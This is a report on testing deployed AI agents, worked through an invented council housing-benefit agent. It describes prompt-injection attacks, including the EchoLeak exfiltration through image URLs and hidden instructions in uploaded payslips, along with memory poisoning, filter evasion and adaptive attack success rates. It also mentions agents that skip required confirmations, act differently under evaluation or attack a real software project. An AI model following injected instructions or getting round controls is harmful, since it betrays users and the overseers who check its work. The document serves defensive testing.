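# Security Testing, Trust and Safety Assurance, and Responsible AI Evaluation of Deployed AI Agents

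## The three assessments and why they are confused

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions through tools, such as reading files or changing records, as well as by producing text. Companies and public bodies now use agents for tasks where a mistake can harm someone's finances, housing or health. The organisation that puts an agent into service is its deployer, and the underlying model often comes from a different company. A deployer needs to find out whether somebody can deliberately make the agent act wrongly, whether it does its job dependably and equally well for everyone, and what harm can follow even when it works as intended. Each of these three questions needs its own evidence, which a safety case (a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use) can later bring together. In practice people group all three under names such as "red teaming"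 or "AI safety testing", and then assume that an agent that passes one assessment has passed them all.

Suppose a city council runs a "benefits agent" that answers residents' questions about housing benefit, reads the payslips and tenancy agreements they upload, and updates their claims.

### What a deployer puts into service

The model, the trained program that takes in text and produces text, is only one part of the benefits agent. The agent uses one tool to search the council's case system and another to write to it. Memory carries information from one conversation to the next. Permissions determine which records the agent may read or change, and which changes must wait for an officer's approval. A layer of ordinary software, usually called the harness or scaffold, passes text between these parts and runs the model repeatedly until the task ends. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*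 (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, includes "little to no human oversight" in its definition of an agent. Many deployed agents wait for approvals, so the definition used here does not specify the amount of oversight.

Developers' published test results can help a deployer rule out a poor model, but they cannot replace a test of the agent. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels: the model; the agent, which is the model with its memory, tools and control loop; and the deployed system, which is agents together with the people and the organisation around them. Each level adds behaviour that a test of the level below cannot show. The paper is about military systems, but the levels apply just as well to a council.

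Suppose a model gets a single step right 98 times in 100, and an agent built on it takes twenty steps to handle a claim. If errors were independent, the agent would handle only about 67 claims in 100 without one (0.98^20 ≈ 0.67). But they are not independent, because each output becomes the next input, so the true figure could be higher or lower. Measuring it requires running the whole agent.

Memory makes agents harder to assess. An agent that has stored a week of conversations is not quite the same agent that the testers examined, even if nobody has declared a change to it. *HEAMS* (2026), a benchmark for agent memory from the Mila institute in Quebec and Mozilla, compared several memory systems and found that a system can score well on performance but poorly on privacy and security. Testing the model without its memory would not detect either problem.

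How much an error matters depends largely on the agent's permissions. If the model misreads a rent figure, an agent that can only talk produces a wrong sentence, but one that can write to the case system produces a wrong payment. Some safeguards are also entirely outside the model, so testing the model alone does not test them. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report*, for example, lists user approvals and permission-based access among the protections of Copilot Cowork, an agent for office work.

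Richard and colleagues point out that, in a deployed system, an agent changes who decides what, even where the technology stays the same. Council officers who used to read every claim may start approving whatever the agent proposes, and no test of the software alone would detect that change.

The tester also has to examine different evidence. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes an agent's outcome, which is the final state of its environment, from the agent's report of it. An agent's statement "I have updated your claim" is not evidence that the claim has changed, so the tester has to check the record.

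### Three questions and their names

Security testing checks whether an adversary can make the agent act against its users or operator. For the benefits agent, the adversary might be a fraudster who hides an instruction in an uploaded payslip. This technique, called prompt injection, places an attacker's instructions in text the agent will read, so that the agent follows them. In 2025, security researchers demonstrated an attack they named EchoLeak, in which a single email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak a company's internal data without the recipient clicking anything.

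Trust and safety assurance does not require an adversary. The assessor has to show that the agent does its job dependably (reliability) and equally well for different groups (fairness). A benefits agent fails on reliability if it misstates the income limit, and on fairness if it states the limit correctly in English but wrongly in Somali. In 2024, New York City's chatbot for business owners answered ordinary questions by telling employers they could take a cut of their workers' tips, which is illegal.

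An agent could pass both assessments and still do damage. Harm evaluation, this report's term for what many organisations call responsible AI evaluation, means finding out what harm the agent can do to people and institutions, including when it works as specified. Australia's Robodebt scheme, a public system that predates AI agents, is the standard cautionary example. It followed its rules by spreading welfare recipients' yearly income evenly across fortnights, and so demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people, many of whom owed nothing.

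Other writers use these names differently. "Trust and safety" has an older meaning on online platforms, where it refers to the staff who police abuse. TSPA's *What We Do*, a page from their professional association, describes their work as developing and enforcing rules for acceptable behaviour and content online. "Responsible AI" can cover all three questions at once. Microsoft includes fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, and inclusiveness under that heading.

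Of these terms, "safety" varies the most in meaning. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the first edition of the assessment mentioned above, includes malicious use under safety, since a safe system must also avoid "being used for nefarious purposes". It uses "security" more narrowly, to mean resilience to technical interference such as cyberattacks or leaks of source code. The 2026 edition distinguishes the two terms in much the same way. Participants in a workshop for the US National Science Foundation could not agree on one meaning of safety. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) sorts their definitions into safety with respect to the system's own states, to adversaries, and to the people who interact with it.

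A supplier who writes "safety-tested" on a proposal could therefore honestly mean almost any of this. From here on, this report names each assessment by the question it answers, whatever its authors call it.

### Accidents, attacks and faulty specifications

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) draws the clearest distinction between safety and security, separating them by whether the harm is intended. It defines safety as a system's property of avoiding unintended harmful outcomes despite uncertainty about its inputs, goals, training data or surroundings, and security as its resilience against intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations.

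They explain the difference with an example from message transmission. Alice sends Bob a message *m* over a noisy line. To catch accidental damage, she attaches a checksum, a short number *S* = CRC(*m*) that anyone can compute from the message by a public rule. Bob receives a possibly altered message *m′* and compares CRC(*m′*) with *S*. If noise has flipped a few bits, the two will almost certainly differ, and Bob knows to ask again. But an adversary on the line, Eve, can replace the message with her own, compute its checksum by the same public rule, and send both, and Bob's check will pass. To stop Eve, Alice needs a message authentication code, *S* = MAC(*m*, *k*), which depends on a secret key *k* that only she and Bob hold. Without the key, Eve cannot produce a code that matches her forgery.

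Even if a checksum caught every accidental error in a million messages, Bob would have no evidence about whether it could detect tampering by Eve. Similarly, a thousand ordinary questions that the benefits agent answers correctly give the council no information about how it would handle a payslip with a hidden instruction, because ordinary residents do not write such payslips. An authentication code also catches accidental damage, but an agent that resists every hidden instruction may still misread an honest payslip, so neither test of an agent can replace the other.

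Lin and colleagues treat security and safety as connected. An attacker who hijacks a self-driving car can cause a crash, so a security failure can become a safety failure. Safety flaws can also weaken security, as when unintentionally weak input checks make an agent easier to manipulate.

Dividing cases by intent yields two categories, however, and Robodebt fits neither well. Nobody attacked the system, and it did not malfunction. Its designers chose the averaging deliberately, though they presumably did not want the hardship. Lin and colleagues would classify such a case under safety, since their definition includes design flaws, misaligned objectives and ethical oversights as well as malfunctions. That works as a classification, but it is less helpful for planning tests because the category combines two tasks that need different methods. To measure reliability, an assessor compares what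 the agent does with what its specification requires. To find harm like Robodebt's, the assessor has to question the specification itself, since results that match the specification cannot show whether it is harmful.

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, bases the argument for this separation on safety engineering, where engineers look for harm that a system may cause while meeting its specification, as well as harm from failed attempts to meet it. In Khlaaf's example, one requirement for a self-driving car is that it move into the correct lane for an approaching turn. A separate safety requirement forbids it to cross a lane boundary if that would force another road user, travelling at a legal speed, to accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. A car could meet the first requirement every time and cause collisions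 in doing so. Khlaaf accuses the AI field of treating "safe" as meaning "does what we intended", and developers who do this never write the second requirement.

*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a reply to the first *International AI Safety Report*, makes the same complaint that people in the field misunderstand safety as the reliability of a model. It also objects to calling harm "unintended" when the malfunction behind it was foreseeable. This matters for any division by intent, because a deployer who did not look for a foreseeable harm can always say that nobody meant it. Deployers lose that excuse when they have to answer the third question. The council, for instance, would have to ask what happens when the agent correctly suspends a tenant's claim over an unanswered letter and the tenant is in hospital.

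### How "red teaming" came to mean all testing

The label "red teaming" probably blurs the three questions more than any other. It names a method, deliberately trying to make something fail, that people can use to investigate any of the three. Someone who hears that an agent "passed red teaming" therefore learns how the testers worked but very little about what they were trying to find out.

The term began with a much narrower meaning. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces it to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussian forces and red for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which a red team played the Soviet Union. In the 1980s, the US National Security Agency applied the idea to computing, with independent evaluators playing the attacker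 to find weaknesses in classified systems. After 2001, such exercises widened to include physical break-ins and attempts to trick staff, but the red team still represented an opponent.

AI developers borrowed the term "red teaming" and applied it to a different activity. At the hacker conference DEF CON in August 2023, thousands of people signed up for a contest, co-hosted by the White House, to make eight language models misbehave. One challenge was to get a model to confidently give a wrong answer to a maths problem; another was to extract a (fake) credit card number. Under this report's classification, the first is mainly a reliability problem and the second mainly a security problem, yet both counted as red teaming. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, observed soon afterwards that coaxing a model with prompts is more like stress-testing software than attacking a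 network. Khlaaf had made the same point in March of that year. A cybersecurity red team tests whether an organisation can detect and respond to a staged attack, whereas people who red-team a language model mostly look for harmful outputs so that the developer can update the model.

The term's meaning has kept broadening. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) describes a wide range of practices that go by this name, including automated ones that are hard to tell apart from ordinary safety benchmarks.

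The term "red teaming" has broadened, but much of its adversarial outlook remains and affects what testers look for. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 22 practitioners who design and evaluate the prompt collections used in red teaming. It concludes that the way these practitioners think about risk leads them to overlook the context of use, the type of interaction and the particular user. It also notes that a tester who pictures a threat as a malicious person tends to miss structural harms, such as a model that treats speakers of a dialect worse. Majumdar and colleagues add that most of this work tests the model on its own, and mostly in English. A benefits agent could do well in such tests and still fail residents when no attacker is involved.

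Red teaming is still useful, but a deployer needs to know what a particular exercise covered. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 lists questions for planning an exercise, which a deployer can also use to review a finished one. They cover what the team tested, which threat it imitated, which weakness it was looking for, what counted as success, and what access and resources it had. If the team tested only the model, the council's agent remains untested. The report also warns that a risk is not necessarily unlikely just because an exercise failed to find it.

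## Describing the agent and deciding which assessment covers each danger

Before anyone tests an agent, its deployer should write down what the agent is for, what it can do and whom it could hurt. Without that record, each team tests for the dangers it already knows, and nobody looks for the rest. The work has six steps:

1. Write the operational design domain, a description of the users, tasks, inputs and conditions that the agent has to handle.
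2. List the agent's tools and permissions.
3. List everyone the agent can affect, including people who never use it.
4. List the hazards (conditions of the system that can lead to harm) and the threats (an adversary's possible actions against it).
5. Rate the severity and likelihood of each.
6. Assign each to an assessment, with a named owner.

The benefits agent, the worked example in this and later sections, is invented, as are all the figures about it. It holds 20,000 conversations a month with a city's residents, reads the letters and payslips they upload, looks up their records in the council's case system, and files changes of circumstances such as a new address or job. An officer must approve any change that would raise a payment, and other changes take effect at once. The agent has no tool for stopping a payment.

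### The operational design domain

The idea comes from automated driving. A car that drives safely on a highway in clear weather may not be safe on city streets or in snow, so engineers state the conditions for which they designed it. Khlaaf proposes doing the same for AI systems, because a general-purpose model has so many uses that nobody could assess its safety across all of them. Aviation authorities likewise certify particular aircraft designs and have no procedure for approving "generic" aircraft.

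The council's description might cover adults who claim housing benefit, or people authorised to act for them, writing in English, Somali or Polish on weekdays when an officer is on duty. Appeals, fraud allegations and anyone facing eviction that week fall outside it, and the agent must pass them to the officer. Residents will not know these limits, so testers also need conversations that cross them, to check whether the agent detects this.

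A narrow description of an agent can leave some of its real use untested, but it is tempting because it makes the assessment easier to pass. If a fifth of the agent's real conversations were about council tax, tests confined to housing benefit would provide no evidence about those 4,000 conversations a month.

Khlaaf divides the description into five categories: the application, the people involved, the "vector" (the part of the system where a harm can arise, such as training data or an interface), protected characteristics such as disability or language, and assets. Khlaaf was writing in March 2023 about models such as GPT-3. None of the categories deals directly with what a system is allowed to do to other systems, so an agent's description needs a separate list of those permissions.

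### Tools, permissions and people

In August 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) issued interim advice after several incidents in which AI models took unsanctioned actions. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the centre wants organisations to ask first how much autonomy the system needs. It also wants them to count every key, access grant and logged-in session as part of the agent's "blast radius", meaning what it could damage. The description of the agent should therefore list the access it actually has, which may be more than its designers planned.

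For each tool, the council records what the agent can read or change, who has to approve, and whether anyone can undo the result. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six cyber security agencies in five countries, recommends classifying an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. One of its scenarios shows why these records need regular review. A company gives a procurement agent broad access to finance systems and contracts, but checks its permissions only at deployment. An attacker later compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's access, and approves payments under its trusted identity.

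The council must also trace the effects of each action in other systems. The benefits agent cannot stop a payment directly, but when it files a change, the case system recalculates the claim and may cut or suspend it. The approval rule guards only against overpayment, so a mistaken change that lowers a payment reaches the tenant without any officer seeing it.

Many of the people at risk never use the chat. Khlaaf distinguishes end users from the people described in the data and the people a model produces results about. For the council, those who don't use the chat include partners and children on a claim, lodgers named in a tenancy agreement, and landlords waiting for rent. Residents who prefer the telephone are also at risk if the council cuts telephone staff once the agent is running.

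Officers need an entry stating what their approval is for. Khlaaf lists nine roles that a "human in the loop" can play, including correcting errors, taking responsibility, slowing a process down and being a "warm body". An officer with forty seconds for each change probably cannot correct many errors, so the council should not count that approval as protection against errors.

### Listing hazards and threats

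Khlaaf defines safety as preventing a system from harming its surroundings, and security as preventing the surroundings, often an adversary, from harming the system. Lin and colleagues' distinction by intent, described in the previous section, usually gives the same result. A hidden instruction in a payslip involves both kinds of harm, since the attacker first corrupts the agent and the agent then damages somebody's claim. To handle such cases, Khlaaf treats a threat as one kind of hazard, so the council can keep a single list that links each attack to the harm it could cause.

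An entry stays on that list even when the agent does what its designers intended, and even when that intent is a moral one. Khlaaf's point from the previous section, that a system can meet its specification and still do harm, also applies to alignment, the match between a system's goals and human values. A statement of values is a requirement like any other, because it describes what stakeholders want. Even if the council writes "act in residents' interests" into the agent's instructions, it still has to find out what happens to a tenant whose rent falls due while the case system processes a correctly filed change.

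Some methods for finding hazards, such as failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), suit AI poorly. Engineers using FMEA go through a machine part by part and record how each part can fail, how often, and with what result. This works for a relay, which wears out at a measurable rate. Software instead fails when particular conditions expose a flaw in its design, and it tends to fail again whenever those conditions return. Khlaaf adds that a trained model's design determines only how it learns, so engineers cannot work out its behaviour from the design. If the benefits agent mistook monthly wages for weekly ones on one large employer's payslips, the error rate over all uploads could be tiny even though every tenant who worked there lost benefit.

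This contrast is slightly overstated for current agents. An agent may read the same payslip differently on two occasions, so its failures are partly random, and repeated runs can measure the random part. But the measured rate applies only to the mix of documents in the test.

Both Khlaaf and the six agencies recommend System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which starts from the actions that control a system instead of from its parts. For each action, the analyst asks what harm could follow if the agent takes it wrongly, fails to take it, takes it at the wrong time, or stops partway. Applied to "file a change of circumstances", these questions produce hazards quickly:

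- The agent files a change that never happened, and the tenant loses money.
- It fails to file a real one, and the council later demands repayment.
- It files after a deadline.
- It deletes the old address and crashes before saving the new one.

The guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also sorts the risks of agents into five groups, which are a useful check on the list. Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than its task requires. Design and configuration risks come from choices such as checking a permission only at start-up. Behaviour risks cover agents that pursue a goal in unintended ways and agents that attackers manipulate. Structural risks are failures that spread between connected agents and tools. Accountability risks arise when nobody can trace why an action happened.

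The five groups are less useful for deciding who should test what. The behaviour group includes both prompt injection, which needs an attacker, and an agent that turns off security updates to keep a server running, which can happen without one. Plain factual mistakes come under accountability. The guidance mentions bias briefly a few times and hardly covers harm from an agent that works correctly, which is understandable because it comes from cyber security agencies. A council that used only this guidance could complete every item and still have no plan for testing fairness.

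### Rating severity and likelihood

The most widely copied rating scheme comes from the US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E. It defines risk as a combination of a mishap's severity and its probability. The highest of the four severity categories, "catastrophic", covers death, permanent total disability or a loss of at least $10 million. "Critical" covers permanent partial disability, injuries that may put three or more people in hospital, or a loss of at least $1 million. "Marginal" covers injuries that lead to at least one lost working day or losses from $100,000, and "negligible" is the lowest category. A matrix then combines severity with probability to give a risk level of high, serious, medium or low.

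On this scale, a tenant who loses £9,000 a year in rent support has suffered a negligible mishap. Khlaaf uses a wider version of the scale. Its critical category includes discrimination that may cause mental or physical harm, and any "consequential error" that affects many people. Its third category, renamed "major", includes consequential errors that affect a few people. This still ranks a single eviction below a lesser error spread over thousands of claims, so the council adds "loss of a home" to the critical category. The military standard permits such tailoring if the responsible authority formally approves it. The council also has to widen the standard's definition of a mishap, which counts only unintentional harm to people and so would leave out attacks and, arguably, schemes like Robodebt.

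Likelihood is harder to assess. The standard's appendix gives example probabilities for each level, and the table applies them to single conversations with the benefits agent.

| Level | Probability per conversation | Cases in 20,000 conversations a month |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 1 in 10 or more | 2,000 or more |
| Probable | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 200 to 2,000 |
| Occasional | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 20 to 200 |
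| Remote | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 0.02 to 20 |
| Improbable | Below 1 in 1,000,000 | Fewer than one in four years |

An error in one conversation out of 10,000 is therefore "remote", and if its severity is critical, the matrix gives a medium risk. But the agent holds 240,000 conversations a year, so the council should expect about 24 such errors annually. The chance of at least one in a year is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^240,000, which is practically 1. Measured per year of service instead of per conversation, the same error is "frequent" and the risk is high.

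The Department of Defense requires programmes to document their numerical definitions of probability levels. It also describes each level for a whole fleet, from "continuously experienced" down to "unlikely to occur, but possible", which suits a council that runs one agent for everybody. Here the council counts ten or more cases a month as probable and a few cases a year as occasional.

Threats have no stable rate, because an attacker whose first payslip fails can upload another, and a flaw that ordinary residents trigger once in 10,000 conversations may work every time for someone who knows about it. The council therefore assumes that somebody will try each attack and rates threats by severity.

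Even for hazards without an attacker, the first likelihood ratings are guesses. Khlaaf's risk template has a field for an index combining severity with probability, but Khlaaf leaves the method of estimating probability to future research. Engineers can start without that estimate by using the military standard, which combines severity with how much control the software has. The result determines how thoroughly they must analyse and test the software. By that rule, the benefits agent's power to lower a payment without approval deserves some of the most demanding tests, even before anyone knows how often the agent gets this wrong.

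### Sorting six dangers

If a danger requires an adversary, the council assigns it to security testing. If the agent departs from its specification without one, the danger goes to reliability assurance, or to fairness assurance where the concern is that some groups fare worse than others. If the harm would happen even though the agent did everything correctly, the danger goes to harm evaluation. The ratings below are the council's first guesses, which test results should replace.

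| Danger | Attacker? | First rating | Assessment | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A letter contains a hidden instruction, and the agent files a false change | Yes | Critical, attempts assumed: high | Security testing | Head of information security |
| A violent ex-partner poses as a resident and learns the new address | Yes | Catastrophic, attempts assumed: high | Security testing | Head of information security |
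| The agent reads a monthly wage as weekly, and the case system cuts the benefit | No | Critical, 20 a month: high | Reliability assurance | Head of benefits operations |
| The agent misstates the income limit more often in Somali than in English, and eligible residents do not claim | No | Critical, 12 a month: high | Fairness assurance | Equalities lead |
| The agent correctly files a new job, and the case system suspends payment for weeks while rent falls due | No | Critical, 50 a month: high | Harm evaluation | Director of housing |
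| A resident asks what would happen if a partner moved in, and the agent files the move without the confirmation its instructions require | No | Critical, 2 a year: serious | Reliability assurance, with security tests of the controls | Head of benefits operations |

Some dangers concern more than one team. Wrong answers in Somali are also reliability failures, but a reliability team that watches the average over 20,000 conversations could miss them, because 12 cases would barely change it. Assigning the danger to the equalities lead means that somebody compares results across languages.

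The real register would list a person's name beside each job title. Mascellino reports that the NCSC's advice also calls for named responsibility. The owner makes sure that the test happens and that someone acts on the result, but should not decide alone whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Under the military standard, a designated authority accepts each risk before anyone is exposed to it, and a user representative must formally agree when the risk is serious or high. A council could give that role to someone who speaks for tenants.

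### The danger that often has no owner

The assessments are most likely to miss the danger in the last row of the table. A resident asks a hypothetical question, and the agent, apparently trying to be helpful, files the partner's move as a fact, even though its instructions required explicit confirmation. The security team can fairly reply that there was no adversary. A reliability team that counts completed tasks may even record a success, because the case system now holds a complete and valid change. Harm evaluators concentrate on what the agent does when it follows its specification, which it did not do here.

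There is a reasonable argument for giving such cases to the security team, because the defences are mostly security controls: narrow permissions, isolation, logs, and a way to halt the agent. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) also reports that in October 2026 three US security agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling "rogue AI agent" incidents. However, the term does not settle which team should be responsible, because in the six-agency guidance "rogue agents" are mainly ones that an attacker has compromised.

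The case fits better under reliability assurance because of the evidence it needs. A security tester searches for an input that makes the agent fail, and one success is enough to prove a weakness. The council needs to know how often the agent breaks its instructions during ordinary work, which requires a large sample of that work. The case also counts as a safety problem under both Khlaaf's distinction by direction and Lin and colleagues' distinction by intent.

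The assignment works only if the specification lists forbidden actions as well as desired results, and the reliability team starts counting a task as failed when the agent uses a forbidden action to complete it. The final claim may be accurate even if the agent opened a neighbour's record to fill in a missing postcode.

A reliability figure from a test could still be too favourable. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents may behave differently under evaluation, and in a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, described in the next section, an agent attacked a real software project. The security team should therefore test the controls on the assumption that the agent itself will try to get around them.

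The council can also do most to reduce this danger through the controls. The military standard ranks safeguards by effectiveness, with removing the hazard by design at the top and signs, procedures and training at the bottom. It advises against relying on the bottom level alone for critical or catastrophic hazards. Instructing the model to ask for confirmation is like putting up a sign. If the filing tool can't run until the resident presses a "confirm" button, the agent can't file anything without confirmation, even if it ignores the instruction.

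### "Low-risk and non-sensitive tasks"

Five of the six dangers are rated high and the other serious, so the ratings do little to rank them. They do make it hard to describe the benefits agent as low-risk, and the six agencies advise organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), the Canadian edition of the guidance, gives the same advice. The benefits agent reads payslips and can affect whether people keep their homes, so on a plain reading of the guidance, the council should not deploy it in this form.

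The guidance is advisory, and parts of it assume riskier uses. It recommends human approval for high-stakes actions, which would be unnecessary if agents were never involved in them. Its caution also reflects the current state of the field, since it advises organisations to plan for unexpected behaviour until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature. It is best read as a strong presumption against safety-critical agents, which a deployer must overcome with evidence about the particular use.

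The council should first try to avoid the problem. The agencies suggest considering simpler solutions, and an ordinary web form could handle a change of address. The council could also have the agent draft changes for officers to file. That would lower the risk of a wrongly cut payment, provided the officers had time to read the drafts, but the agent would still handle sensitive letters and could still misstate the income limit in Somali.

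If the council goes ahead anyway, good test scores alone will not justify the decision. The agencies write that gaps in current evaluation methods can make reliable validation of an agent's security "nearly impossible". A safety-critical agent therefore needs limits that hold even when tests miss something: few permissions, actions that an officer can reverse, and a gradual release that begins with the least harmful tasks. The top claim of its safety case must specify the use and setting in which the council considers the remaining risk acceptable.

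## Security testing: can someone make the agent act against its users or operator?

The council's register lists two dangers for the head of information security to investigate: a hidden instruction in an uploaded letter, and a violent ex-partner who poses as a resident to learn a new address. The entries describe what an attacker might achieve but not how. Testers find out how by listing the people who might attack and the channels they could use, trying the attacks, and attacking again after each fix.

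### Adversaries and what they can reach

Security engineers call this planning threat modelling. For each adversary, the council records what they want, what they can put in front of the agent, and what they can learn from its response. An attacker who sees how each attempt turned out can improve the next one.

| Adversary | Aim | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Dishonest claimant | A higher payment than the facts justify | Chat and uploads on their own claim, with the result of every attempt |
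| Violent ex-partner | The resident's new address | Chat, plus personal details that help to pass identity checks |
| Fraudster who writes to residents | False changes to claims, or personal data | Letters that honest residents upload, usually without seeing the result |
| Organised criminals | Records in bulk | Any of these channels, with money and automated tools |
| Someone inside a supplier's systems | Data, or a way into the council's network | Software and updates that the agent relies on |

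Identity checks do not stop the fraudster who writes to residents. An honest resident logs in, uploads a letter that seems to come from a letting agency, and unknowingly delivers the attack to the agent.

A defence against one adversary may be useless against another. The "confirm" button proposed in the previous section gives an honest resident a chance to stop a false change, but a dishonest claimant will press it. The council therefore has to record which adversary each control is meant to stop and test the control against that adversary.

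### Where untrusted text enters

A language model receives the council's instructions, the resident's question and the contents of a letter as one sequence of text. Developers label the parts and train models to give some parts more authority than others, but the model can still treat a sentence in the letter as an order. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a blurred boundary between data and instructions.

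The council needs a diagram of every route by which an outsider's words can reach the model. Uploads and chat messages are the obvious routes, but officers also paste sentences from letters into case notes, which the agent reads months later. File names, search results, stored memories and messages from other software can also contain text that an attacker wrote.

The diagram also has to show how data can leave the system, as the EchoLeak attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot demonstrates. The attacker sent an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot, which had no effect until the employee asked Copilot a question on a related subject. Copilot then searched the employee's mail and files, retrieved the email along with internal documents, and followed the instructions. It put internal data into the web address of an image, and the employee's software sent that data to the attacker's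 server when it requested the image. Microsoft has since patched the flaw (CVE-2025-32711).

The leak came from a combination of ordinary features: reading email, searching documents and displaying images. None of them would look alarming in a separate test. If the benefits agent writes summaries for officers, and the officers' screens load images from the web, the council has the same combination and should test it from the letter through to the screen.

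### Classes of attack

In direct prompt injection, the attacker talks to the agent and tries to persuade it to break its rules. The ex-partner would probably start this way, perhaps with only a plausible story about a lost password. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts the instructions in something the agent will read, such as a payslip. Testers should try both in every language the agent serves, since a model may resist an instruction in English but follow it in Somali. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) describes a Chinese set of test prompts that exposed weaknesses English-centred sets had missed.

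An attacker can also misuse a tool that is working properly. The search tool is meant to find the resident's own claim, but it could also find a neighbour's. A series of calls may reveal a secret even when each call looks harmless. For example, an agent that refuses to state an address might still confirm or deny an attacker's guesses at the street, one after another. Testers therefore have to examine whole sequences of actions.

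Excess privileges determine how much damage a successful attack can do. A tester can check for them without running the model, by logging in with the agent's credentials and trying to open records or make changes that the agent should never need. If the attempt works, the council has a serious finding, however well the model behaves. The six-agency guidance discussed in the previous section, which the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security also publishes, advises organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access.

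In a memory poisoning attack, someone plants a false "fact" or instruction in one conversation, the agent stores it, and the harm occurs in a later conversation. Tests that reset the agent after every attempt, as automated tests usually do, can't detect this. The council needs tests that span several sessions, including some in which one resident plants the text and another is affected.

Finally, an attacker can compromise a component, such as the program that extracts text from scanned letters. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) recommends checking third-party tools and integrations before deployment. A useful test is to replace a component with one that returns hostile output and see how far the damage spreads.

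In 2026 NVIDIA reported on six months of assessments by its red team, covering agents from simple coding tools to assistants that run all the time. When the team could exploit an agent, it usually found the same weaknesses: no control over who could reach the agent, tools that would run arbitrary code, no limits on outgoing network connections, and passwords or keys that the agent could read in plain text. All four are faults in the software around the model. The council should look for them before anyone writes a hostile letter, because they are easier to find and fix than a model's tendency to follow instructions in documents.

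### Why a fixed list of attacks understates the risk

The easiest security test is to run a published list of attacks and measure the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. This rate is useful for checking that an update has not reintroduced an old vulnerability, but it usually underestimates what a determined attacker could do.

In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, part of the government's National Institute of Standards and Technology, showed that hijacking attempts can succeed far more often when attackers put effort into tailoring them to an agent's model. It tested an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo, a public test environment with simulated email, banking, travel and messaging tools. Each test paired a legitimate task with a hidden instruction to do something else. The strongest attack already available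 for AgentDojo succeeded 11% of the time. Red-teamers then wrote new attacks for this model, and the strongest of those succeeded against the same agent 81% of the time.

A published list of attacks is almost always out of date, because developers can train models and filters to resist what is on it. An adaptive attacker studies the defence in place and works around it. Srivastava and colleagues cite a study in which disguised text, such as look-alike letters and invisible characters, got past widely used filters in up to 100% of cases. They also cite a system that generates new tests as it runs and that exposed substantially more unsafe behaviour than fixed collections of tests did.

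Adaptive testing of the benefits agent might go as follows. Testers put 500 letters with hidden instructions through a copy of the system, and the agent files a false change in 10 cases. The council then adds the confirmation button. When the testers upload the same 10 letters again, the button appears each time and the test residents decline the change. If testing stopped here, the council would record the problem as fixed.

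Instead, testers who know about the button write another 500 letters, and 4 of them succeed. The agent writes the summary that appears beside the button, so a hidden instruction can make a false change look harmless. The council has to redesign the system again so that the filing tool generates the summary directly from the change it is about to make. Replaying the old letters could not have exposed this weakness, because they were written without a button in mind.

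After each fix, the testers should also put ordinary letters through the agent to check that it still handles them correctly. A filter that rejects every letter containing the word "must" would stop many attacks, but it would also block many legitimate letters from landlords.

### The largest public test, and how current agents do

The best evidence on what motivated attackers can do comes from a competition held from 8 March to 6 April 2025, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) by researchers at the security company Gray Swan AI, the UK AI Security Institute and several universities. Almost 2,000 participants attacked agents built on 22 models from companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. The organisers wrote 44 scenarios with simulated tools, each with a rule the agent had to follow and a precise definition of a violation. In one, the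 attacker had to make a medical assistant disclose another patient's records. Participants did not know which model they were attacking, but they saw the result of each attempt immediately and competed for $171,800 in prizes.

Participants in the competition made about 1.8 million attack attempts, of which more than 62,000 (roughly 3.4%) succeeded. The organisers define the attack success rate by user session, which gives 12.7%. Counted by behaviour, the rate is 100%, because participants repeatedly got every model to commit every type of violation they were asked to produce. Since all three figures describe the same competition, a supplier who quotes an attack success rate should also have to state what it is a percentage of.

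Indirect attacks succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for direct attacks. The gap was wider for forbidden actions, as opposed to forbidden words, at 36.8% compared with 4.2%. Differences between the scenarios may explain some of the gap, but the council still has good reason to spend more of its testing budget on letters than on chat.

The organisers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and ran them against 19 models, including some that had not been in the competition. A single query produced violations for 20% to 60% of the behaviours, depending on the model. With ten queries, the rate approached 100% for most models. One attack template, in which only the harmful request changed, worked for 58% of behaviours on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and for 33% on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

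Attacks also transferred between models, particularly between models from the same developer. This weakens the defence of noticing repeated failures and blocking the sender, which many deployers rely on. A fraudster can refine a letter on another agent built on the same model, so that only the final version appears in the council's logs.

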